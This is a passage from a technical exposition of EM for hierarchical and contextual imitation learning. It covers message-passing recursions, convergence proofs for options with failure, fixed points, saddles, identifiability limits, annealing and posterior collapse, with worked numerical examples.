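α_t(*z*ₜ, *b*ₜ) ∝ Σ h_t(*z*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ, *b*ₜ) α_{t−1}(*z*ₜ₋₁, *b*ₜ₋₁), summed over *z*ₜ₋₁ and *b*ₜ₋₁;

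β_t(*z*ₜ, *b*ₜ) ∝ Σ h_{t+1}(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) β_{t+1}(*z*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁), summed over *z*ₜ₊₁ and *b*ₜ₊₁.

The sign ∝ means that the program rescales each message so that its entries add up to 1. The forward pass starts from a guess about the intent just before the recording began, and the backward pass starts from equal values at the last step. The posterior at each step, which statisticians call the smoothing distribution, is their rescaled product:

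q_t(*z*ₜ, *b*ₜ) ∝ α_t(*z*ₜ, *b*ₜ) β_t(*z*ₜ, *b*ₜ).

Fitting the termination rule also requires the joint posterior of the previous intent and the decision to end it:

q̃_t(*z*ₜ₋₁, *b*ₜ) ∝ [ Σ α_{t−1}(*z*ₜ₋₁, *b*ₜ₋₁) ] × [ Σ h_t(*z*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ, *b*ₜ) β_t(*z*ₜ, *b*ₜ) ],

where the first sum runs over *b*ₜ₋₁ and the second over *z*ₜ. Each pass takes on the order of T × K² × 2 operations for T steps. For the kitchen example that is 3,200, and doubling the length of the demonstration only doubles the work.

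Suppose an agent has two equally likely intents, "go left" and "go right", and moves in the intended direction 80% of the time. At each step, it ends its current intent with probability 0.2 and then picks either intent with equal probability, so the intent changes with probability 0.1. The recorded moves are left, right, left.

| Step | Action | Probability of "go left", from the steps so far | From the whole recording |
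|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | right | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 3 | left | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Before the second action, the probability of "go left" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The move to the right lowers it to 0.74 × 0.2 / (0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8) = 0.416. The backward message then accounts for the third action, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the second intent was "go left" and 0.26 if it was "go right". The weights are now 0.416 × 0.74 = 0.308 for "go left" and 0.584 × 0.26 = 0.152 for "go right", so the probability of "go left" rises to 0.67, and the move to the right looks more like a slip than a change of intent.

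### Three supervised problems

The M-step maximises

Q = (1/T) [ Σ q̃_t(*z*ₜ₋₁, *b*ₜ) log π_b(*b*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ₋₁) + Σ q_t(*z*ₜ, *b*ₜ) log π_lo(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ) + Σ q_t(*z*ₜ, *b*ₜ = 1) log π_hi(*z*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ],

where the sums run over the steps and over the hidden values. If the three policies have separate parameters, each part is a separate supervised-learning problem. The middle part is behavioural cloning with posterior weights: in the example, the move to the right trains the "go left" policy with weight 0.67 and the "go right" policy with weight 0.33. The first part is a yes-or-no classification problem in which the labels are probabilities. The last trains a classifier that predicts the next intent, and a step counts only as far as an intent probably ended there.

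The first sum starts at *t* = 2, so it leaves out the termination decision at the first step. The proof that the likelihood never falls therefore holds only approximately, but the missing term is one of about *T* and hardly matters in a long recording.

Daniel and colleagues tried the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the controller had to swing it back and forth first. They wrote a demonstration controller with a central region that kept the pendulum steady and two outer regions that accelerated it. Given five demonstrations, EM with three options usually converged in about five rounds, and the learned policy produced similar swings. But it used only two of the options, one for steadying and one for both kinds of acceleration. They had not expected the options to match the demonstrator's, since the method is meant only to reproduce the behaviour.

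### A correction to the messages

Zhang and Paschalidis (2021), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, found an error in how Daniel and colleagues defined the messages in 2016. The 2016 forward message is the probability of the actions so far and the current intent, given the states so far. The backward message is the probability of the later actions, given the later states and the current intent. Zhang and Paschalidis applied Bayes' rule and found that the posterior needs a further factor, the probability of the later states given the current intent. This factor isn't constant, because the intent influences later actions and the actions influence later states. Zhang and Paschalidis include it by defining their messages as joint probabilities of states and actions.

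The mistake probably did no harm in practice. The recursions printed in the 2016 paper are the same as the ones above, so a program that followed them would have computed the correct posterior.

### Why the proof needs intents that sometimes fail

The proof in the last section showed only that the likelihood never falls. Zhang and Paschalidis wanted to prove the stronger result that the estimated parameters approach the expert's true parameters θ*. For this they needed the model to "mix", meaning that the posterior at one step hardly depends on distant parts of the recording.

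The proof establishes mixing one step at a time. Whatever the previous intent was, each new pair (*z*ₜ, *b*ₜ) must have at least some fixed positive fraction of its probability under a common reference distribution. The standard options model violates this condition. For example, the pair in which the previous intent continues and the new intent is "go right" has zero probability if the previous intent was "go left", but positive probability if it was "go right".

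Zhang and Paschalidis therefore changed the model to "options with failure". When an intent should continue, it does so with probability 1 − ζ, and with probability ζ the agent draws an intent uniformly from all K. The old intent then has probability 1 − ζ + ζ/K and each of the others has ζ/K, so every pair of old and new intents is possible. The standard model is the case ζ = 0. They think the proof could be extended to this case by considering several steps at once. This seems plausible, because an agent can end "go left" at one step and continue with "go right" at the next.

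With ζ above zero, the influence of distant steps shrinks at least geometrically. Suppose a learner has T steps of a recording that really extends forever in both directions. At step *t*, its posterior differs from the one based on the endless recording by at most

ρ^(t−1) + ρ^(T−t), with ρ = 1 − ε²ζ/K.

The difference between the two posteriors is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. Zhang and Paschalidis set the constant ε to half the smallest probability that the termination rule can give to either decision. In their numerical example, described below, that smallest probability is 0.1, so ε is 0.05. With ζ = 0.1 and K = 2, this gives ρ = 1 − 0.05² × 0.1 / 2 = 0.999875. Each term in the bound then takes about 5,500 steps to halve, which is longer than their shortest recording. The bound covers the worst case over all the policies that the model allows, and the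 actual difference can shrink much faster. The bound is enough for a proof about very long recordings, but it gives little idea of how long a recording has to be.

### EM with infinite data

The convergence proof follows a technique that Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu published in 2017, and begins with a hypothetical learner that has an infinitely long recording. This learner's M-step maximises Q̄(θ′ | θ), the limit of Q as T goes to infinity, where θ is the old parameter setting that produced the posteriors and θ′ is the new one.

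Q is an average over steps, but the usual law of large numbers doesn't directly prove that this limit exists. Each term contains a posterior that depends on the whole recording, so adding data changes all the earlier terms. Zhang and Paschalidis replaced each posterior with one that is based on an infinitely long recording and so doesn't change as T grows. Mixing ensures that this replacement changes Q by at most a constant divided by T.

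The results rest on these assumptions:

- The expert follows an options-with-failure policy of the form that the learner fits, and the learner knows ζ.
- All the policy's probabilities are positive and change smoothly with the parameters.
- The recording starts after the expert's behaviour has settled into its long-run pattern.
- Q̄(θ′ | θ*) is strongly concave in θ′: it has a single peak, and its downward curvature is at least some λ > 0 everywhere.
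- Within some distance *r* of the truth, each M-step has a single best answer.

Let M̄(θ) be the result of one infinite-data round that starts from θ. A round that starts from the true parameters θ* returns them unchanged, so M̄(θ*) = θ*. If the round starts from a wrong θ, the posteriors are somewhat wrong, which distorts the function that the M-step maximises. Let γ be a number such that the slope of this function at M̄(θ) differs from the slope of the correct function Q̄(· | θ*) there by at most γ‖θ − θ*‖.

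The contraction result follows from comparing two slopes at M̄(θ), taking the case where this point isn't on the edge of the allowed range. The distorted function has its peak there, so its slope is zero, and the slope of the correct function can therefore be at most γ‖θ − θ*‖. But the correct function peaks at θ* with curvature of at least λ, so its slope at M̄(θ) must be at least λ‖M̄(θ) − θ*‖. Together these give

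‖M̄(θ) − θ*‖ ≤ κ ‖θ − θ*‖, with κ = γ/λ.

If κ is below 1, every round multiplies the error by κ or less, and the infinite-data version converges to the true parameters. κ is below 1 when the M-step objective has a sharp peak and mistakes in the old policy have little effect on the posteriors, for example because each intent leads to clearly different actions.

### The guarantee for a finite recording

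With a finite recording, each M-step lands slightly away from M̄(θ). Call the largest such deviation Δ, taken over all starting points within distance *r* of the truth. If *e*ₙ is the error after *n* rounds, then *e*ₙ ≤ κ*e*ₙ₋₁ + Δ. Applying this repeatedly adds up Δ(1 + κ + κ² + …), which gives the main theorem:

‖θ⁽ⁿ⁾ − θ*‖ ≤ κⁿ ‖θ⁽⁰⁾ − θ*‖ + Δ/(1 − κ).

For any Δ up to (1 − κ)*r* and any failure probability above zero, the bound holds for all *n* if the recording is long enough. The limit on Δ keeps the estimate in the region where the assumptions apply, since an error of *r* becomes at most κ*r* + (1 − κ)*r* = *r* after one round. Suppose κ = 0.9, Δ = 0.005 and the initial error is 0.17. After 20 rounds, the first term has shrunk to 0.02. The second term is 0.05, ten times Δ, regardless of the number of rounds, but a longer recording can reduce it.

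The authors called this the first performance guarantee for learning such a two-level policy from states and actions alone, but a practitioner would need much more. The theorem doesn't give the required length of the recording, because that depends on the form of the policies. It also assumes that the learner uses the right policy form and number of intents, while in practice people often use a flexible neural network and choose the number by trial on held-out data. A typical neural network violates the concavity assumption, because swapping two of its internal units changes the parameters but not the policy, so there can't be only one peak.

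The learner's initial parameters must also be within *r* of the true ones, which it doesn't know. Zhang and Paschalidis mention finding a starting point for EM with spectral methods, which estimate hidden-variable models without alternating between inference and parameter updates.

The authors acknowledge that κ < 1 is hard to verify for any practical policy. They derive an upper bound on γ, but it contains the factor 4K/(ε²ζ), which is 32,000 in their example and far too large to show that κ < 1. The factor also grows without limit as ζ approaches zero, which corresponds to the standard options model.

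### Four states and two intents

The numerical example has four states in a row, numbered 1 to 4. Moving left takes the agent to a random state among its current one and those to its left, and moving right works the same way in the other direction. One intent is to reach the left end and the other is to reach the right end. Three numbers describe the expert:

- θ_hi = 0.6 is the probability that a new intent is to reach the nearer end.
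- θ_lo = 0.7 is the probability of moving towards the intended end.
- θ_b = 0.8 is the probability of ending an intent once the agent is at its target. Elsewhere, the probability is 0.2.

The learner knows that the failure probability ζ is 0.1. It starts from (0.5, 0.6, 0.7), which is 0.173 from the true parameters. Its M-step has an exact formula. For example, the new θ_lo is the share of moves towards the intended end, weighted by the posterior for the intent. Zhang and Paschalidis generated 50 recordings, discarded the first 10,000 steps of each to let the behaviour settle, and ran EM on the next 5,000, 8,000 or 10,000 steps.

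The average error fell exponentially at first, and longer recordings gave lower errors, as the theorem would predict. But after about 300 rounds, the error rose slightly and then levelled off. The authors traced this to runs that had converged to bad stationary points, where the likelihood of the recording is flat but the parameters are wrong. They suggest stopping early, but a practitioner would find it hard to know when, because the true error can't be observed and the likelihood of the recording keeps rising or stays level.

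With 8,000 steps, about 60% of runs at least halved the initial error. The worst tenth of runs improved about as fast as the others for the first ten rounds, so fast early progress didn't predict success.

The starting point mattered a great deal. In another test, the authors lowered each true parameter by a random amount between zero and *w* and started EM from there. With *w* = 0.1, the start was already so close that EM could improve it only a little. With *w* = 0.2, the average error fell by at least half. With *w* = 0.3, EM failed to get close to the true parameters, possibly because θ_lo then starts below 0.5 in a third of runs, so the learner begins with a policy that usually moves away from the intended end. This can't happen with *w* = 0.2. By contrast, changing the learner's guess about the first intent altered the average error after 1,000 rounds by at most 0.7%.

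The example therefore shows that the method converges as the theorem describes and that this depends on a good starting point. The setting is about as easy as possible, with three unknown numbers, the correct model and thousands of steps.

### Learning in one pass

Batch EM sweeps through the whole recording in every round. Giammarino and Paschalidis (2021), in *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, developed a version that processes each state-action pair once and then discards it. It keeps a table that estimates how often each combination of previous intent, termination decision, current intent, state and action has occurred, with a separate copy for each intent the expert might have now. When a new action makes one current intent more probable, the copy for that intent gets more weight. This also revises the estimates for earlier steps, so it replaces the backward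 pass. Once there is enough data for the table to be reliable, the algorithm updates the policies after every pair.

An online E-step takes on the order of |S| × |A| × K³ × 2² operations, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of different states and actions in the recording. For the four-state example, that is 256 operations, compared with 80,000 for a batch E-step on 10,000 steps. But the online version runs 10,000 E-steps, which take as much computation as 32 batch E-steps, so it saves E-step computation if the batch version needs more than about 32 rounds.

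Giammarino and Paschalidis compared the two versions on four simulated tasks, with two intents, the same neural networks and the same training time. The versions earned similar rewards on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a lunar lander. The online version did better on a grid world, where the recording was long compared with the number of different states and actions. The rewards don't measure whether the inferred intents were correct.

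Both versions also added terms to the M-step that rewarded policies for using every intent about equally often, choosing different intents in different states, and acting differently under each intent. These terms discourage the outcome of the pendulum experiment, where one of three options went unused. But they also mean the M-step no longer maximises the likelihood alone, and they can push the model towards equal use of intents that the expert used unequally. The paper gives no convergence guarantee for the online algorithm, and the 2021 theorem doesn't cover it because the running table mixes posteriors computed under many earlier versions of the policy.

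## Theory: where the procedure stops, and which stopping points are bad

The convergence guarantee for changing intents applies only if the learner starts near the true model. From other starting points, EM can stop at a model that reproduces the demonstrations badly, or at one that reproduces them as well as any model could but has the wrong hidden variable. More computation can fix the first problem, but the second requires different data.

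### Fixed points of exact EM

The log-likelihood equals F plus a KL term. After an exact E-step, the KL term is zero at the current parameters θ. Zero is the smallest value it can take, so if it changes smoothly, its slope at θ is also zero. The log-likelihood and F therefore have the same slope at θ. At a fixed point, the M-step returns θ, so F is at its maximum there. If θ is not on the edge of the allowed range, the slope of F at θ is zero, and so is the slope of the log-likelihood. The same holds for the sum over all demonstrations.

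Every interior fixed point of exact EM is therefore a stationary point of the likelihood. It may be a local maximum, a saddle point (a peak in some directions and a valley in others) or, rarely, a local minimum. *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM* (Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi, 2024) makes the same argument for a model in which a hidden router picks one of several predictors for each input, much as a hidden context picks a policy.

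The argument fails at the edge of the allowed range. In the four-demonstration example, suppose context 2 starts with zero probability of going left. Any recording that contains a left then has zero probability in context 2, so EM fits that context only to the recording without lefts, and its probability of going left stays at zero. Context 1's probability of going left settles at about 0.67 and the log-likelihood at −12.32, compared with −9.27 for the best model. The likelihood would rise steeply if context 2 had a small positive probability of going left, but EM can't make that change. A programmer can avoid this by giving every action a positive starting probability.

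Wu (1983), in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm*, proved that for a broad class of models every limit point of EM is a stationary point of the likelihood. If the likelihood has a single peak and is smooth enough, EM converges to that peak. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data*, had argued that the parameters converge because the squares of their steps have a finite sum. This argument fails because steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on can move the parameters any distance, even though their squares add up to only about 1.64.

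For most models with hidden variables, the likelihood has several peaks. Vaida (2005), in *Parameter Convergence for EM and MM Algorithms*, showed that EM still converges if the stationary points are isolated, the M-step has a single best answer at each of them, and some smoothness conditions hold. Without a single best answer, EM can cycle. In Vaida's example, the M-step always has two equally good answers of opposite sign, and a rule for choosing between them makes EM alternate forever. *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques* (2026) adds that the parameters can also grow without bound while the likelihood converges. This can easily happen in imitation. If an expert always turns left at some junction, a neural network can keep increasing its weights to push the probability of left closer to 1. This does little harm because the policy itself hardly changes.

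### Missing information and speed

Take a model with one parameter, at a small distance *e* from a local maximum. Let C be the downward curvature of F near the maximum and K the upward curvature of the KL term. The log-likelihood is the sum of the two, so its downward curvature is C − K and its slope at distance *e* is −(C − K)*e*. F has the same slope there. The M-step moves to the peak of F, which is a step of slope divided by curvature, or −(C − K)*e*/C. The remaining distance is

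*e* − (1 − K/C)*e* = (K/C)*e*.

C measures how precisely the demonstrations would determine the parameter if the learner knew the hidden variable. K measures how much of that precision the learner loses by not knowing it. The ratio K/C is the fraction of missing information, and each round multiplies the error by this fraction. If the fraction is 0.99, halving the error takes 69 rounds. *Homeomorphic-Invariance of EM* (Kunstner, Kumar and Schmidt, 2020) gives the version for many parameters, where C and K are matrices and the largest eigenvalue of C⁻¹K determines the slowest rate.

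In the four-demonstration example, the context of each recording is almost certain near the best model, and each round shrinks a small error to at most 2.5% of its size. Kunstner and colleagues point out that the missing fraction is often much larger early in training, when the model can't yet separate the contexts. A likelihood that barely rises in the first rounds is therefore poor evidence that EM has finished.

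In a simulation with 1,000 data points and two linear predictors, Fruytier and colleagues found that EM needed far fewer rounds than gradient descent. They started both methods close to the true parameters, so the result doesn't show that EM can get near those parameters from a poor starting point.

### Starting both contexts at 0.5

If both contexts start at 0.5 in the earlier example, where the four demonstrations have 5, 4, 1 and 0 lefts, each demonstration has the same probability in both contexts, so all the weights are ½. In the M-step, each context receives all 20 actions at half weight. Half of them are lefts, so both policies stay at 0.5. The log-likelihood stays at −13.863, and the result is ordinary behavioural cloning. If both contexts start at 0.6, they reach 0.5 after one round and stay there. Contexts with identical policies get weights equal to the prior, so they learn from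 the same data and remain identical.

Now start at ½ + ε and ½ − ε, where ε is small. To a close approximation, a recording with *n* lefts has a weight of ½ + 2(*n* − 2.5)ε on context 1. The M-step divides the weighted number of lefts by 10, as before:

*x* = [ ½ Σ *n* + 2ε Σ *n*(*n* − 2.5) ] / 10 = (5 + 34ε) / 10 = ½ + 3.4ε.

Context 2 moves by the same amount in the other direction, so the difference between the policies grows 3.4-fold per round. This growth factor is the variance of the left-counts divided by the variance expected if a single policy had produced all the recordings by going left half the time. The left-counts have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of (6.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 6.25)/4 = 4.25. The expected variance is 5 × ½ × ½ = 1.25, which gives 4.25/1.25 = 3.4. By a formula that Dempster and colleagues derived, the growth factor is also the fraction of missing information in this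 direction. A value above 1 means that the likelihood curves upwards, so the fixed point isn't a maximum.

If both policies move in the same direction, the next round returns them to 0.5. The fixed point is therefore a saddle, and any small difference between the policies lets the procedure escape it. A difference of ε = 0.000001 grows past 0.1 in the tenth round. Escape is slower from the saddle in Vaida's example of estimating a correlation from twelve pairs of measurements, eight of which lack their second value. EM stays at zero correlation if it starts there, while positive and negative starting values lead to equally good maxima at 0.58 and −0.58. Near zero, the estimate grows by 9% per round, so it takes about 26 rounds to grow tenfold.

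In general, if the expert goes left in a share *p* of all actions and each recording has T actions, the growth factor is the variance of the left-counts divided by T*p*(1 − *p*). With left-counts of 3, 3, 2 and 2, it is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so a small difference between the policies shrinks to zero and EM returns to cloning. Cloning is the right answer here because the recordings vary no more than a single policy's would.

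### One action per demonstration

Suppose each demonstration contains a single action and half of the actions are lefts. The variance of the left-counts is 0.25, the same as one shared policy would give. The growth factor is therefore 1, so a difference between the contexts stays the same size.

The same holds for large differences. Let context 1 go left with probability *p* and context 2 with probability 1 − *p*. The E-step gives each left weight *p* on context 1 and each right weight 1 − *p*. Since lefts and rights are equally common, the M-step sets context 1's probability of going left to *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)) = *p*, so every pair (*p*, 1 − *p*) is a fixed point. They all have the same likelihood, because the overall probability of a left is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½ for every *p*.

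The likelihood has a ridge, a line of models that fit the demonstrations equally well. The point EM reaches on the ridge depends on where it starts. A start at (0.6, 0.4) stays there, while a start at (0.9, 0.3) ends near (0.82, 0.18). More demonstrations of this kind wouldn't help, because the recordings would look the same whether the expert goes left 90% of the time in one context and 10% in the other, or 50% of the time in both.

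A long demonstration has the same problem if the intent changes too quickly. If the expert draws a new intent at random before every action, 100 steps carry no more information about the intents than 100 separate recordings of one action. The learner can infer a context or intent because it influences several actions in a row.

Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, worked out how many actions are enough when the learner also has to estimate how common each context is. With *m* contexts, 2*m* − 1 actions per demonstration always determine the model, apart from the order of the contexts, and 2*m* − 2 sometimes don't. For two contexts, the number is three. The following models show why two actions can be too few:

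| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demonstrations in each context | 50%, 50% | 80%, 20% |
| Probability of left in each context | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.1 |
| One action: left | 50% | 50% |
| Two actions: both left | 29% | 29% |
| Three actions: all left | 18.5% | 17.3% |

Three actions are enough in principle to tell the models apart, but the difference is only 1.2 percentage points. About 4,000 recordings are needed for that difference to reach two standard errors.

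Fewer actions suffice if the contexts differ in more ways. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) lowers the requirement to (2*m* − 1)/(*k* − 1) if every set of *k* contexts has linearly independent action probabilities, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With five contexts, all independent, three actions are enough instead of nine. According to *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020), two actions are enough under a stricter condition, which holds, for example, if each context has an action that the expert takes in no other.

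These theorems assume that the actions in a demonstration are independent draws from one distribution. In a real task, actions depend on the state, and in many states they carry no information about the hidden variable. A driver on a straight, empty road may behave the same way for an hour with or without ice at the bends, but a single skid can reveal the ice if the learner knows the physics. The formulas are therefore a guide to what makes a hidden variable recoverable, but they can't be used to calculate how many seconds of driving to record.

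### Failures of optimisation and of identifiability

| Outcome | Cause | Symptom | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric saddle | Contexts start with the same policy | All contexts act alike | Different random starting policies |
| Poor local maximum | Two contexts share one group of demonstrations while a third covers two groups | Runs end at different likelihoods | Restarts, annealing, a better starting point |
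| Swapped labels | Renaming the contexts doesn't change the likelihood | Runs differ only in the order of the contexts | A few labels |
| Ridge | Demonstrations contain too little evidence about the context | Runs end at the same likelihood with different policies | Labels or more informative demonstrations |
| Too many contexts | The model has more contexts than the expert's behaviour | Duplicate contexts, or contexts that fit a single recording | Held-out demonstrations, early stopping |
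| Too few contexts | One context has to cover several behaviours | Averaging within a context | More contexts |
| Posterior collapse | The policy can do without the hidden variable, or the inferred values carry no information | The posterior equals the prior for every demonstration | A lower weight on the KL term, a policy with less memory |

Saddles and poor local maxima are failures of optimisation, where a model with higher likelihood exists and a longer or wider search can find it. Ridges and swapped labels are failures of identifiability. The likelihood is already as high as it can be, and the true model fits the demonstrations no better than its rivals do. Posterior collapse can have either cause, while using the wrong number of contexts is a mistake in the model's design.

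Running the procedure from several starting points helps tell the first two kinds apart. If the likelihoods differ, the runs with lower ones are failures of optimisation. If the likelihoods agree but the policies differ by more than the order of the contexts, the cause is probably a lack of identifiability. Agreement on both is reassuring, but every run may still have missed the same better model.

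### Restarts and annealing

Suppose a model with three equally common contexts is fitted to six recordings of 20 actions each, two with 18 lefts, two with 10 and two with 2. The best policies go left with probabilities close to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the log-likelihood is −60.3. EM can also stop near 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, at −67.1, where two contexts share the mostly-left recordings and the third averages the other four. Small changes don't help, because neither of the duplicate contexts fits the recordings with 10 lefts well enough to be assigned them. Cloning would score −83.2, so this stopping point looks good if it is compared only with cloning.

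Suppose each run picks three of the recordings at random and uses the share of lefts in each as the initial probability of left in one context. Of the 20 possible choices, 8 include one recording of each kind and lead to the best model. The other 12 start with two identical policies, which stay identical. A single run succeeds 40% of the time, and the probability that ten runs all fail is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If at least one succeeds, choosing the run with the highest likelihood gives the best model.

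Restarts work less well with many contexts. For some mixtures of equally common, well-separated Gaussian clusters, the probability of reaching a good solution from a random start falls exponentially with the number of clusters, even with unlimited data. A better starting point may then help more than further restarts. Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, mention experiments by Arun Chaganty and Percy Liang on mixtures of regressions, in which EM performed well when started from a rough estimate based on the data's moments. Zhang and Paschalidis also report that EM usually improves a spectral estimate.

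Annealing makes the E-step less certain at first. It replaces the posterior with

*q*(*z*) ∝ [ p(*z*) p_θ(τ | *z*) ]^β,

and raises β gradually to 1. At β = 0 every context gets the same weight, and at β = 1 the step is exact. In the six-recording example, setting β to 0.2 frees a learner from the poor maximum. The two contexts at 0.9 take over most of the half-left recordings and drift down to about 0.69, while the third context falls to 0.17. As β rises again, any slight difference between the duplicates grows, and they separate towards 0.9 and 0.5.

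Annealing also has to escape the symmetric saddle, where the growth factor in the four-demonstration example becomes 3.4β. The contexts merge into one cloned policy below β = 0.29 and can separate only above that value. Annealing is not guaranteed to find the best model in general, because the first separation to appear as β rises may not lead to it.

### Choosing the number of contexts

The likelihood of the training demonstrations can't determine how many contexts to use. If the learner also fits the prior, adding a context never lowers the best achievable likelihood, because the new context can duplicate an existing one and split its prior probability. In the pendulum experiment by Daniel and colleagues, the spare option went unused. With a flexible policy, a spare context can do more harm by memorising details peculiar to a single demonstration.

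The variance ratio helps detect the opposite mistake. If one context covers the recordings with 10 and 2 lefts, its policy goes left with probability 0.3. The counts have a variance of 16 around their mean of 6, while a single policy would give an expected variance of 20 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 4.2. The ratio of 3.8 shows that the context is averaging two behaviours. In the original example, the recordings with 5 and 4 lefts have a ratio of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56, which gives no reason to split them.

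Practitioners usually choose the number by testing on held-out demonstrations. These can also show when to stop training, if their likelihood starts to fall while the training likelihood still rises. The theoretical support for early stopping is weak. Balakrishnan and colleagues derive a number of rounds after which the remaining error comes mostly from the limited data. Further rounds then bring little benefit, but the result doesn't show that they do harm. Zhang and Paschalidis saw error rise after 300 rounds, which is more direct evidence of harm, though from a single small example.

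### What a few labels add

With two equally common contexts, the models (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same likelihood because they differ only in the order of the contexts. With five contexts, there are 120 such orderings. The swap is harmless if the aim is only to reproduce the range of the expert's behaviour. It matters if someone wants to request the behaviour for ice by name or averages the parameters of two runs. The average of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is (0.5, 0.5), the cloned policy. Known physics can prevent the swap. If skids happen mostly on ice, the context with the skids has to be the icy one.

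A single label can do the same. If a person marks the recording with five lefts as context 1, the policies (0.9, 0.1) make that recording 0.9⁵/0.1⁵ = 59,049 times as probable as the swapped policies do. The label also moves the procedure away from the symmetric start (0.5, 0.5), to (0.60, 0.33) after the first round and (0.81, 0.14) after the second.

Labels help with a ridge too, but the learner needs more of them. In the single-action problem, suppose the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the learner has 20 labelled actions and unlimited unlabelled ones. From the unlabelled actions it can learn only that the two probabilities add up to 1. It has to estimate *p* from the labelled ones, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/20) = 0.067, which only more labels would reduce.

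Seo and Unhelkar (2024) note the same ambiguity in *IDIL*, a method for learning from experts whose intents change. Different models of an expert's intents can produce the same states and actions equally often, so their objective also compares how often each intent occurs with each state and action. Because the demonstrations don't record the expert's intents, the method infers them with a hard E-step under the current model. This makes the policy consistent with the inferred intents but adds no evidence about the true ones. That evidence has to come from intent labels, which the method accepts for some of the demonstrations, or from restrictions on the model.

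### Posterior collapse

In posterior collapse, the policy ignores the hidden variable and the posterior equals the prior for every demonstration. The symmetric start at 0.5 is the simplest case. If the policy ignores the context, the actions carry no information about it, so the E-step returns the prior. The M-step then receives contexts that carry no information about the actions, so using them does not improve the policy's fit.

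For exact EM with a memoryless policy, this state was an unstable saddle. If the policy has memory, leaving the state may not improve the likelihood. In the four-demonstration example, with policies of 0.9 and 0.1, the first action is a left half the time. After one left, the probability of another is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A policy that conditions on its past actions can produce these probabilities without any context. It then gives every recording exactly the same likelihood as the model with context, so the demonstrations cannot distinguish the two models, which is a failure of identifiability.

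Using an inference network further favours models that ignore the context, because the evidence lower bound penalises any gap between the network's posterior and the true one. When a model ignores the context, its true posterior is the prior, which the network can easily output without a gap, whereas any inference error lowers the bound for a model that uses the context. If the two models have the same likelihood, training on the bound therefore favours the one that ignores the context. Giving the policy less memory rules out this solution, but may also make the policy worse at the task.

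For a given weight λ on the KL term, the best posterior is proportional to p(*z*) p_θ(τ | *z*)^(1/λ), so when the contexts are equally common, λ has the same effect as annealing with β = 1/λ. The growth factor at the symmetric point becomes 3.4/λ, so the collapsed state is stable for any λ above 3.4. The remedies for collapse and for poor local maxima therefore conflict. Starting with a small λ, the remedy against collapse, makes the learner commit to contexts before the policy learns to do without them, whereas annealing delays that commitment.

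This helps explain why Morton and Kochenderfer needed a λ far below 1 for their driving model. A λ of 1 would have been 50 times the proper weight of 0.02, and a weight that large favours collapse even with perfect inference.

### Fixed points that approximate E-steps create

The proof at the start of this section depends on *q* being the exact posterior. With any other *q*, the KL term may not have its minimum at θ, and the M-step can stop at a point where the gradient of the likelihood is not zero.

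A hard E-step can produce spurious contexts in this way. Take the recordings with 3, 3, 2 and 2 lefts out of 5, which were no evidence for two contexts. Suppose the learner assigns the first two to context 1 and the others to context 2. The policies become 0.6 and 0.4. A recording with three lefts then has probability 0.035 in context 1 and 0.023 in context 2, so the hard E-step keeps it in context 1. By symmetry, the recordings with two lefts stay in context 2. The learner therefore stops at a log-likelihood of −14.19, which is worse than cloning's −13.86. The hard E-step creates this fixed point by rounding each recording's weight on its more probable context from 0.6 up to 1. Exact EM keeps the weight at 0.6, so from the same policies it moves to 0.52 and 0.48 in one round and then on to 0.5 for both.

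An inference network can have the opposite effect and hide contexts that exist. In the extreme case, it outputs the same posterior for every demonstration. Every context's policy is then trained on the same weighted mixture of the data, and all the policies converge to the cloned policy. Exact EM would leave this point as soon as the policies differed slightly, but the network's posterior doesn't reflect that difference. A less extreme network may merge only the contexts it can't distinguish. Training the network for longer helps if it is lagging behind the policy, but if its design prevents it from representing the posterior, the design has to change.

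Approximate M-steps also add error. Kunstner and colleagues proved, for a common class of models, a bound on how close EM gets to a stationary point. If the M-steps fall short of their optima, the bound grows by the average shortfall, so it shrinks to zero only if the M-steps become more accurate over time.

When the hidden variable has few possible values, a learner can check for spurious stopping points by running a few rounds of exact EM from where the approximate method stopped. If the policies change and the likelihood rises, the approximation caused the method to stop there.

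## Exactly solvable examples: when the learner takes its own actions as evidence

Suppose EM has worked perfectly, so the learner has the expert's true policy for every context, a correct model of the environment, and an E-step that gives the right posterior for any recording. The learner can still fail when it acts for itself. The E-step counts every action as evidence about the context, but only the expert's actions are evidence, because they depended on the context.

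In the icy bend example, drivers brake on 90% of icy mornings and 20% of dry ones. If a recording shows a driver who didn't brake, the probability of ice falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.1 / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 0.04. Now the learner drives without a forecast and happens not to brake. If it applies the same formula to its own drive, it also gets 0.04, and then 0.005 after a second bend without braking, even though the probability of ice is still 0.25.

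### Two posteriors for one history

Write *h*ₜ for the history (*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ). If the expert produced it, the posterior for the context is the one from the E-step:

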